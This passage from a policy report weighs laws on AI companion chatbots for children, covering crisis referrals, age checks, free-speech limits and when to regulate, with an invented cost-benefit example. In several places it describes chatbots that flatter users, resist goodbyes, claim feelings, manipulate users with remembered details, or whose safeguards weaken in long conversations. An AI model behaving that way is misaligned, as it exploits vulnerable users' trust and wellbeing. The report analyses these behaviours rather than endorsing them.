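There is better evidence for crisis referrals, at least when they do more than show a phone number. Adam Jaroszewski, Robert Morris and Matthew Nock (2019) ran a randomised trial on Koko, an online peer support service that used software to detect users in crisis. Some of these users received only a list of crisis services, while others also got a short message addressing common reasons for not contacting one. Those who got the message were 23% more likely to report using a service. These self-reports do not show whether anyone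 was safer, but they suggest that the wording of a referral affects whether people use it.

The laws leave the wording of crisis referrals to companies. In the Raine case, OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. If that is right, ChatGPT repeatedly did the one thing New York's 2025 law spells out, and it was not enough. Adam's Law goes further by requiring an alert to a parent or a direct connection to a helpline, though nobody has yet compared the two.

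#### Design limits

The British trial by Kirk and colleagues supports limits on chatbots that act like friends. It gives less support to the rules on memory, because memory made little difference to most outcomes. Personal topics increased reliance more than warmth did, but neither state forbids children from raising them. Neither should, because a child in trouble may tell a chatbot before anyone else.

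Limits on memory and session length may also help prevent safeguards from failing. OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so a one-hour cap could end a child's session before they do. A company could test this by comparing the safety of its replies in the first hour and the third. Unlike the voluntary limits in the social media trials, a default that only a parent can change is hard to ignore, though a child could get around it by opening another account.

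#### Age limits

As in Australia, the effectiveness of an age rule depends on the age checks. Adam's Law relies mainly on an age signal from the phone's operating system or app store, based on what the account holder entered at setup. This spares each chatbot company from collecting identity documents, but one false birth date, perhaps entered with a parent's help, could remove the protections in every app on the phone. A company can avoid the problem by giving children's protections to everybody, an option the British code also offers.

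### Free speech and age checks

On 27 June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-check law in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, by six votes to three. The law applies to websites on which more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. Adult sites argued that making adults prove their age burdened their right to see lawful material. They said the law should therefore face strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American free speech law, which few laws survive.

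The majority upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for a law to pass than strict scrutiny. It reasoned that states may keep children from sexual material that is obscene for them, that this power includes requiring proof of age, and that the burden on adults was incidental. The dissenting judges thought strict scrutiny should apply because the law directly restricted adults' access to protected speech.

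The ruling mainly helps states that want age checks on erotic role-play with chatbots. It offers much less support for age checks on companions that send messages such as "I missed you." The majority's reasoning depends on children having no right to the restricted material, but they do have a right to most other speech, which is why the Court in 2011 struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. If a chatbot's replies count as speech that users have a right to receive, an age check for ordinary conversation could still face strict scrutiny. Texas's law also covered only sites with a large share of sexual material, whereas New York's requires checks for general assistants that adults use mainly for work.

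Whether chatbot output counts as speech remains open, since the Character.AI case settled before an appeal. A company that challenged New York's law would first have to persuade a court that it does.

Some provisions are more vulnerable to legal challenge than others. American courts are usually more tolerant of laws that require companies to state uncontroversial facts about a product, such as that a chatbot is not human. Adam's Law requires risk assessments. These resemble the part of California's design code that the Ninth Circuit blocked because it made companies give opinions on harmful content, but under Adam's Law a company assesses its own chatbot instead of other people's posts, which may help the state defend it. New York's bans on flattery, opinions and emotional appeals are the most vulnerable, since they single out kinds of expression and leave key words undefined. A limit on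 session length should be easier to defend because it does not depend on what the chatbot says.

### Enforcement so far

Neither New York nor any Californian user appears to have won a case under the 2025 laws. The best-known lawsuits rest on older law. Levy reports that when eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, they alleged violations of their consumer protection statutes. Those statutes apply to conduct from before November 2025, including what happened to Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, and many carry heavy penalties.

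The attorneys general relied partly on the companion laws when they objected to the sale of Character.AI. A buyer of a companion app now has to consider legal duties that did not exist when the app was built.

No court appears to have ruled on whether any of the four laws is constitutional. New York's 2026 law is likely to be the first tested in court, because it takes effect within weeks, applies to the largest AI companies, and requires them to change how their chatbots speak. NetChoice challenged California's design code before it took effect, and a similar suit could stop New York's rules before anyone can measure what they do.

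## Whether to act early or wait for evidence

New York and California have passed laws on AI companions without trial evidence on teenagers. Legislators who act at this stage may restrict a product that does little harm, but if they wait, a harmful product may spread until it is hard to change. Economists studying decisions such as whether to clear a forest worked out how to compare mistakes of this kind in the 1970s.

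### The value of waiting

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that delay has a value of its own when a decision is hard to reverse, its effects are uncertain, and people expect to learn more about them. Waiting lets the decision-maker use what people learn in the meantime. Economists call this value quasi-option value.

The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* illustrates the choice between acting early and waiting for evidence with a forest that a government could clear for farming. The government knows what the crops would be worth, but not whether the forest contains valuable genetic material. Keeping the forest is worth 320 if it contains the material and 60 if it does not. Waiting for one period and then clearing it is worth 140.

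Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely. A government that commits now to keeping the forest forever can expect 190, the average of 320 and 60. A government that waits can keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it otherwise, so it can expect 230, the average of 320 and 140. With the option to wait, clearing the forest at once therefore has to be worth more than 230, rather than 190, the threshold in an ordinary cost-benefit study.

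Opponents of early regulation can argue for waiting if a rule would be hard to reverse. Companies redesign their products around a rule, small firms close, and legislators rarely return to old statutes. Congress has not changed COPPA's age threshold since setting it in 1998. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, warns that premature regulation may lock in early designs and stifle experimentation.

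The argument for waiting reverses when a product is becoming entrenched, because the government cannot easily undo the effects of leaving it alone. Collingridge described this problem. The OECD finds the same conflict in climate policy, where a government that delays avoids spending money it could not recover but allows warming it cannot reverse.

*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), a technical text with a chapter on climate, explains that waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while acting early is better when they learn slowly and damage may come suddenly. It reports that in realistic climate models irreversible damage usually matters more than the reasons to wait, which favours a carbon tax soon. For AI companions, the choice similarly depends on whether researchers learn about the effects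 faster than the products become entrenched.

Waiting is useful only if people learn something in the meantime. Governments that waited to regulate Instagram learned slowly, partly because researchers depended on Meta. Option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known, can also be small compared with the ordinary costs and benefits. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value mattered much less than properly estimating what the forests were worth.

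### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a new chatbot will be on the market for 20 years and is either harmful or harmless. Researchers will find out which at the end of year 10. If it is harmful, it does 10 units of harm a year. A rule imposes a burden of 1 unit a year, including what companies spend and what users lose. A rule that starts at launch prevents 50% of the harm. A rule that starts after year 10 prevents only 25%, because by then users are attached and the company has built its business around the features the rule targets.

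If the product is harmful and the government waits, the first ten years bring 100 units of harm. Each of the next ten years brings 7.5 units of harm and 1 of cost from the rule, which adds 85 and makes the 20-year total 185. If the government acts at launch, each year brings 5 units of harm and 1 of cost, for a 20-year total of 120. If the product is harmless, waiting brings no harm or cost, while acting early brings a cost of 10, provided the government repeals the rule when the studies come in.

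| | Harmful product | Harmless product |
|---|---|---|
| Act at launch | 120 | 10 |
| Wait for proof | 185 | 0 |

Acting early therefore saves 65 if the product is harmful and wastes 10 if it is not. The expected saving equals the expected waste when 65*p* = 10(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of harm, so the break-even chance is 10/75, or about 13%. Above that, acting early is better on average. If the government never repeals the rule, the waste is 20 instead of 10 and the break-even chance rises to 20/85, or about 24%.

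These percentages are illustrative, not estimates of how likely AI companions are to do harm, or how much. Changing the example's assumptions one or two at a time shows which ones affect the answer. The results are as follows.

| Assumptions | Acting early is better if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|
| As above | 13% |
| The government never repeals the early rule | 24% |
| A late rule works as well as an early one | 20% |
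| A late rule works as well, and the government never repeals the early rule | 33% |
| The rule costs 3 a year instead of 1 | 43% |
| An early rule prevents 25% and a late one 50%, but the government improves the early rule in year 10 | 40% |
| An early rule prevents 25% and a late one 50%, and the government never improves the early rule | No chance is high enough |

Without entrenchment, an early rule is worthwhile if the harm it is expected to prevent each year exceeds the burden it imposes. The rule prevents 5 units of harm if the product is harmful and imposes a burden of 1 unit whether or not it is harmful, so it is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above 20%. Entrenchment lowers this threshold to 13%, because a government that waits also ends up with a weaker rule later. Making the rule permanent raises the threshold, for the reason Arrow and Fisher gave.

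The choice between acting early and waiting depends heavily on the cost of the rule. If the rule costs 3 units a year, adopting it late would not even be worthwhile, because it would prevent only 2.5 units of harm. Counting only what companies spend on compliance will underestimate this cost if the rule also takes away comfort that some users get from the product.

In the last two rows, the government acts before it understands the problem, as Congress did with engagement-based design when it wrote COPPA. If an early rule works half as well as an informed one and nobody ever improves it, waiting is better even when the product is certain to be harmful, with a total cost of 160 compared with 170 for the early rule. Being able to revise a rule can therefore matter more than how soon it starts.

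Good timing cannot make an ineffective rule worthwhile. A rule that prevented 5% of the harm would save 0.5 units a year and cost 1, so its costs would exceed its benefits whenever it was adopted. Reminders that a chatbot is not human may be this ineffective, though they probably also cost very little.

The example leaves out that real products help some people and hurt others, that evidence comes in gradually, and that governments can choose something between a full rule and none. It also assumes that proof arrives in year 10 whatever the government does, the assumption researchers most want to change.

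### Acting before there is proof

In her 2025 essay *We Are Rushing Into the Same Mistakes We Made With Social Media*, Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall University, argued that governments had only a short time to act on companions, because outsiders can influence a new technology's design and business model only briefly. Academics spent years urging companies to build privacy into their products, but people were already used to having little of it by the time the public and policymakers heard them. Bernstein thought companion companies were not yet as entrenched as social media companies. She also expected less opposition to a minimum age, because companions were not yet a mainstream part of youth culture.

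In *From Bans to Recalls* (2026), a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, Bernstein proposes regulating companions the way governments regulate drugs and medical devices. American regulators currently treat software as a medical device only if its maker intends a medical use. She would have them consider its effect on health instead. Before launch, a company would have to show that its companion had working safeguards, did not encourage excessive use and did not displace human relationships.

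An agency could order a recall of companions already on the market. Bernstein points out that most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary, because companies know the regulator can force one. A companion recall might need only a software update, as when carmakers correct a fault remotely. She argues that bills usually described as bans, such as the GUARD Act in Congress, are really recalls, because they would take unsafe companions away from children until companies redesigned them.

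She writes that "Delay is not a neutral choice", because all users serve as the test group in the meantime. Users also find changes harder to accept the longer they have had a companion, as Replika's users did. She does not expect the market to correct itself, because a company that voluntarily makes its product less engaging will lose users to competitors that don't.

Some of her claims are stronger than the evidence. She writes that companions actively accelerate the loneliness epidemic, and supports her case partly with the link between heavy ChatGPT use and loneliness, which is not causal evidence. Her proposal can still stand, because requiring companies to prove safety does not depend on having already proved harm.

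A more serious difficulty with pre-market approval is that a company would have to follow a large number of children for years to show that a companion does not displace friendships. No consumer technology appears to have passed such a test. Bernstein notes that regulators first return more than a third of drug applications with a request to fix deficiencies, and that most of those resubmitted are eventually approved. But a drug company usually knows in advance which measurement will count as success. Until regulators agree on such a measurement for companions, requiring proof of safety would in effect ban them.

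She also answers two objections. The first is that foreign companies will ignore American rules, and she replies that Apple and Google could remove their apps from American app stores. That would not block companions that people use through a web browser. The second is that children will get round age limits. She replies that a rule can change what most companies build even if some children get round it. This is reasonable, although Australia's early results show that many companies may do little until a regulator punishes one.

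Luca Belli, who co-founded a team at Twitter in 2017 to study the ethics of its algorithms, gives priority to outside testing. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026), he recalls that social media companies gave researchers access to internal data and then withdrew it. Twitter ended free access for academics in 2023 and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram, in 2024.

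Belli says chatbot companies are now in a similar position, because they choose the tests, define the harmful behaviour and publish the results. He thinks the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, mostly leave this arrangement in place. He suggests EU food law as an alternative model, since it defines what counts as safe and national authorities take their own samples.

When nobody knows how harmful a product is, an audit requirement has an advantage over a ban. It takes little away from users if the product turns out to be harmless, and it gives the government information it would not otherwise have. In the worked example, it would reduce the losses from acting early and bring proof sooner. Auditors could count how often a chatbot flatters a user or resists a goodbye, but unlike food inspectors, who have agreed limits for bacteria, they could not yet say how often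 is too often.

### Copied rules and recurring panics

Ambrose, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, warns that legislators are applying ineffective social media rules to chatbots. Ambrose advises against age checks for all users, bans for minors, time limits and rules aimed at sycophancy, but accepts that recent suicides and violence involving young people have shown a need for regulation. The disagreement with Bernstein is therefore about which rules to adopt.

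Ambrose recommends parental controls, clear standards for conversations about suicide, more research funding and a "child flag". Parents could switch on the flag when they set up a child's device, and it would signal to apps that the user is under age, so adults would not have to prove their age to every service.

The record on social media supports part of this argument. Companies avoided asking about age under COPPA, and most Australian children with accounts kept them in the first months of the country's age limit. But parental controls protect only the families that use them, and a flag that parents have to set has the same weakness. It is also too early to call time limits a failure, because the disappointing trials tested voluntary limits and Meta's compulsory ones have not started.

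A broader reason for caution is that adults have often been wrong about new media. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes how the paediatrician Mary Preston studied hundreds of American children in 1941 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. The number of radios Americans owned had grown from 1.5 million in 1923 to 44 million by 1940. Most parents now would be glad if their children listened to radio plays instead of looking at their phones.

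Orben divides these episodes into four stages. The public becomes alarmed about a technology, and politicians take up the concern but hand the search for answers to scientists. The scientists start almost from nothing, because they treat each technology as unlike the last. By the time they have useful results, attention has moved to a newer technology. She describes how an American task force blamed television for contributing to violence, although important earlier research had found that television did not make children more aggressive.

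Past panics are a good reason not to treat public alarm as evidence, but a weaker reason to assume that companions are safe. People stopped worrying about radio without anyone having proved it harmless, and radio, unlike companions, did not reply to children in a voice designed for them. The history of false alarms is most useful as a starting estimate of the chance of harm. If one past alarm in five turned out to be justified, the estimate would be 20%. In the worked example, that is enough to justify an early rule that the government repeals if the product proves harmless, but not a permanent rule.

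Orben's main complaint is that research is too slow to guide policy. Someone could accept her whole account and still want governments to act sooner on AI companions than they did on social media, as long as they studied the results.

### Getting evidence sooner

Orben and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University address this problem in a 2025 report in *Science*. According to the University of Cambridge, they argue that technology companies leave safety research to independent scientists who have little money and no access to the data. Strong evidence therefore arrives late, which weakens governments' ability to regulate and gives companies less reason to study safety. Companies then cite the lack of evidence when they resist rules. Matias says some executives have allegedly refused to invest substantially in safety research without causal evidence, which they also decline to fund.

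One proposal, called minimum viable evidence, would have a panel of experts or members of the public decide how much evidence is needed before researchers and policymakers start testing possible remedies. The panel would require less if a company obstructed independent research and was not open about its own testing. Scientists would test safer designs while they were still investigating the harm.

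This lower standard would apply to testing a remedy, which is a smaller step than imposing one on everybody. For example, a company might have to offer a less flattering companion to a random tenth of its teenage users and report how they fared. The British researchers who compared warm and cold chatbots have already run a similar test without a company's help, though only with adults.

Orben and Matias also want public registries of harm, like the car crash databases that have made vehicles safer. A registry could quickly reveal a new kind of failure, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous advice after an update. It could not show how common the failure was, because people choose whether to report. It would also work badly for loneliness, which is harder to trace to a product than a crash is. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and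 colleagues, 2025) examines why years of social media research have produced so little agreement or usable advice.

Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025) argue in *From social media to artificial intelligence* that the best way to prepare for research on AI and young people is to identify and fix the repeated shortcomings of social media research. A UK government research summary advises policymakers to support experiments and evaluations of natural experiments if they want causal evidence on whole populations within two or three years.

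Faster evidence reduces the loss from either mistake. Suppose the studies in the worked example finish in year 3, before the rule has lost any of its force. If the product is harmful, waiting for them loses 12 units more than acting at once, instead of 65. If it is harmless, acting at once wastes 3 units instead of 10.

Early rules can also slow learning. If every country barred under-18s from AI companions, nobody would find out how a well-designed one affects them. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites economic modeling by Joshua Gans in which people learn about a technology only if somebody adopts it. In response to this problem, Bernstein suggests that companies could test a recalled companion on a limited scale before it returned to the market.

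Koh and Sanguanmoo, economists at MIT, study a developer who learns about a product's dangers privately and always wants to go further than the regulator would. They find that the safest policy lets the developer experiment freely up to a firm limit and then stops it. Without one, the developer may grow slightly more confident each time nothing terrible happens and continue past the point where the regulator would have stopped. The regulator should adjust the limit as its confidence in the product's safety changes, which requires the regulator to have its own expertise.

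For companions, such a limit might cap the number of teenagers who could use a new feature until a regulator had seen the results. The model fits rare disasters better than a slow change in children's friendships, and it assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) use a different model and reach a compatible conclusion, that when society can learn about a technology's risks over time, it should adopt the technology gradually and usually speed up later.

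### How far the social media record applies

All these arguments rely on social media as a precedent, and the two kinds of product have much in common. Appel (2024) compared them feature by feature in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*. Both record what people do, infer their preferences and make decisions through opaque processes. Appel considered their differences mostly a matter of degree for the purposes of regulation.

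Some of the differences Appel described between AI and social media have since shrunk. Appel wrote that leading AI companies relied on subscriptions, while social media companies relied on advertising. OpenAI now shows ads to some ChatGPT users, as Belli points out, which gives it more reason to keep people talking. Appel also noted that a chatbot usually waits for a prompt, whereas a feed keeps supplying material, but some companions now start conversations themselves.

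#### Private conversations

Friends, parents or researchers may see a post on Instagram, but only the user and the company see a conversation with a companion. Bernstein thinks this makes parents less likely to notice a child's use. Belli adds that outsiders can study a social media algorithm by collecting the public posts it recommends, but to study real chatbot conversations they have to ask users to donate them. The case for giving auditors access is therefore stronger for companions than it was for social media.

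Privacy also weakens some rules borrowed from social media. Wu (2026), in *Governing AI Companionship*, thinks regulators could apply age limits and notice-and-takedown, in which a platform removes harmful material after somebody reports it. Notice-and-takedown would suit characters that users create and share, as on Character.AI, but it would do little about a reply that only a distressed teenager has read, because she would have to report it herself.

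Companion companies have more control over what their users see than social media companies do. Instagram mostly deals with bullying and harassment after a user has posted it. A chatbot company's own product writes each reply, and the company can check it before it appears. Rules about what the product may say to a child are therefore easier to apply to companions in practice, although American free speech law may not allow all such rules.

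#### Telling secrets directly

Social media companies infer what people want from how they behave. In Belli's example, someone who often looks at pictures of dogs may see advertisements for a vet. But people tell chatbots directly about their illnesses, debts and affairs. In *AI companions*, an article for the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, Demanuele and Arai argue that the chatbots' design encourages this, because people confide in something that seems to care about them.

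COPPA and the British design code are more relevant than their age suggests, because legislators can ban the sale of intimate conversations, or their use in advertising, without first proving that companions make anyone lonelier. The proposed sale of Character.AI's chats showed that this risk is real. A ban could take effect early with little downside for users, and would protect them even if companions turned out to be good for mental health. It would not stop a companion from manipulating a user with what it remembered about her.

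#### Less pressure to join

Teenagers join Instagram largely because their friends are there, and one who leaves alone may be left out. An AI companion works equally well if nobody else at school uses it, so a parent can refuse one without cutting a child off from her friends. There is therefore less need for a national age limit to help families act together. Trials that ask individuals to stop using a companion should also capture more of its effect than similar trials of social media do.

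Attachment to a companion can still make it hard to leave. Demanuele and Arai observe that social media makes people crave attention from other people, while a companion makes them crave attention from the product. When they wrote, Character.AI's active users averaged two hours a day on the service. A person who quits loses a character that remembers years of conversation, and may not be able to move it to another service. So companions probably become entrenched as individual users grow attached to them. If so, an early rule would avoid much of the distress of losing a companion.

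Hidden like counts and limits on strangers' messages have no direct counterpart in a one-to-one chat, where the nearest equivalents are limits on flattery, claims to have feelings and messages that discourage people from leaving. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced teenage ChatGPT accounts that rule out romantic chats and any suggestion that the chatbot has personal feelings about the user, according to the Associated Press's *A Reckoning on Social Media Addiction Came Late for Many Kids* (2026). This was less than four years after ChatGPT's launch, whereas Instagram was almost 14 years old when Meta introduced teenage accounts there in 2024.

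#### Benefits for lonely users

Providing comfort is a companion's main purpose, though social media also comforts some people. In short trials people felt less lonely after a conversation, but longer trials found little lasting benefit. Bernstein cites a study of students using Replika in which 3% said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. They could be mistaken, but even a few such cases should count as a loss from a rule. In the worked example, increasing that loss from 1 to 3 units a year raised the break-even chance from 13% to 43%.

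The people who benefit from AI companions may also be the ones at greatest risk. Bernstein reports early research suggesting that young people with weak social skills are the most likely to retreat to chatbots and the least likely to seek the human contact that would help them. If that is right, a ban would remove comfort from the teenagers it was meant to protect, and leaving companions unregulated could keep them isolated. Regulating how companions behave, for example by requiring them to encourage teenagers to see friends, would avoid having to choose between a ban and no regulation. Researchers have not yet tested whether such encouragement works.

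#### One product with many uses

Meta can limit teenagers' social media use by measuring their time on Instagram and locking the app. Time on ChatGPT is more mixed, and two hours might include an essay, a recipe and a conversation about a break-up. A time limit on the whole product would interrupt homework, while a limit on emotional conversation would require OpenAI to classify everything a teenager writes. Experts told the Associated Press that, for reasons like these, the protections in Meta's settlement would be hard to apply to AI.

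Rules on features avoid some of this difficulty. A company can stop its chatbot from claiming to miss a teenager without determining whether she is using it for homework. But legislators still have to decide which products the rule covers, and New York's first law left OpenAI room to argue that ChatGPT was exempt.

Products with many uses can also become entrenched faster. Many schools and employers now depend on general assistants, while few would object if a small companion app disappeared. The companies that make general assistants also have far more money and political influence. Bernstein said in 2025 that companions were not yet part of mainstream youth culture, but by that autumn most American teenagers used chatbots, which can serve as companions. Governments may have more time to restrict purpose-built companion apps than to change how general assistants talk to people.
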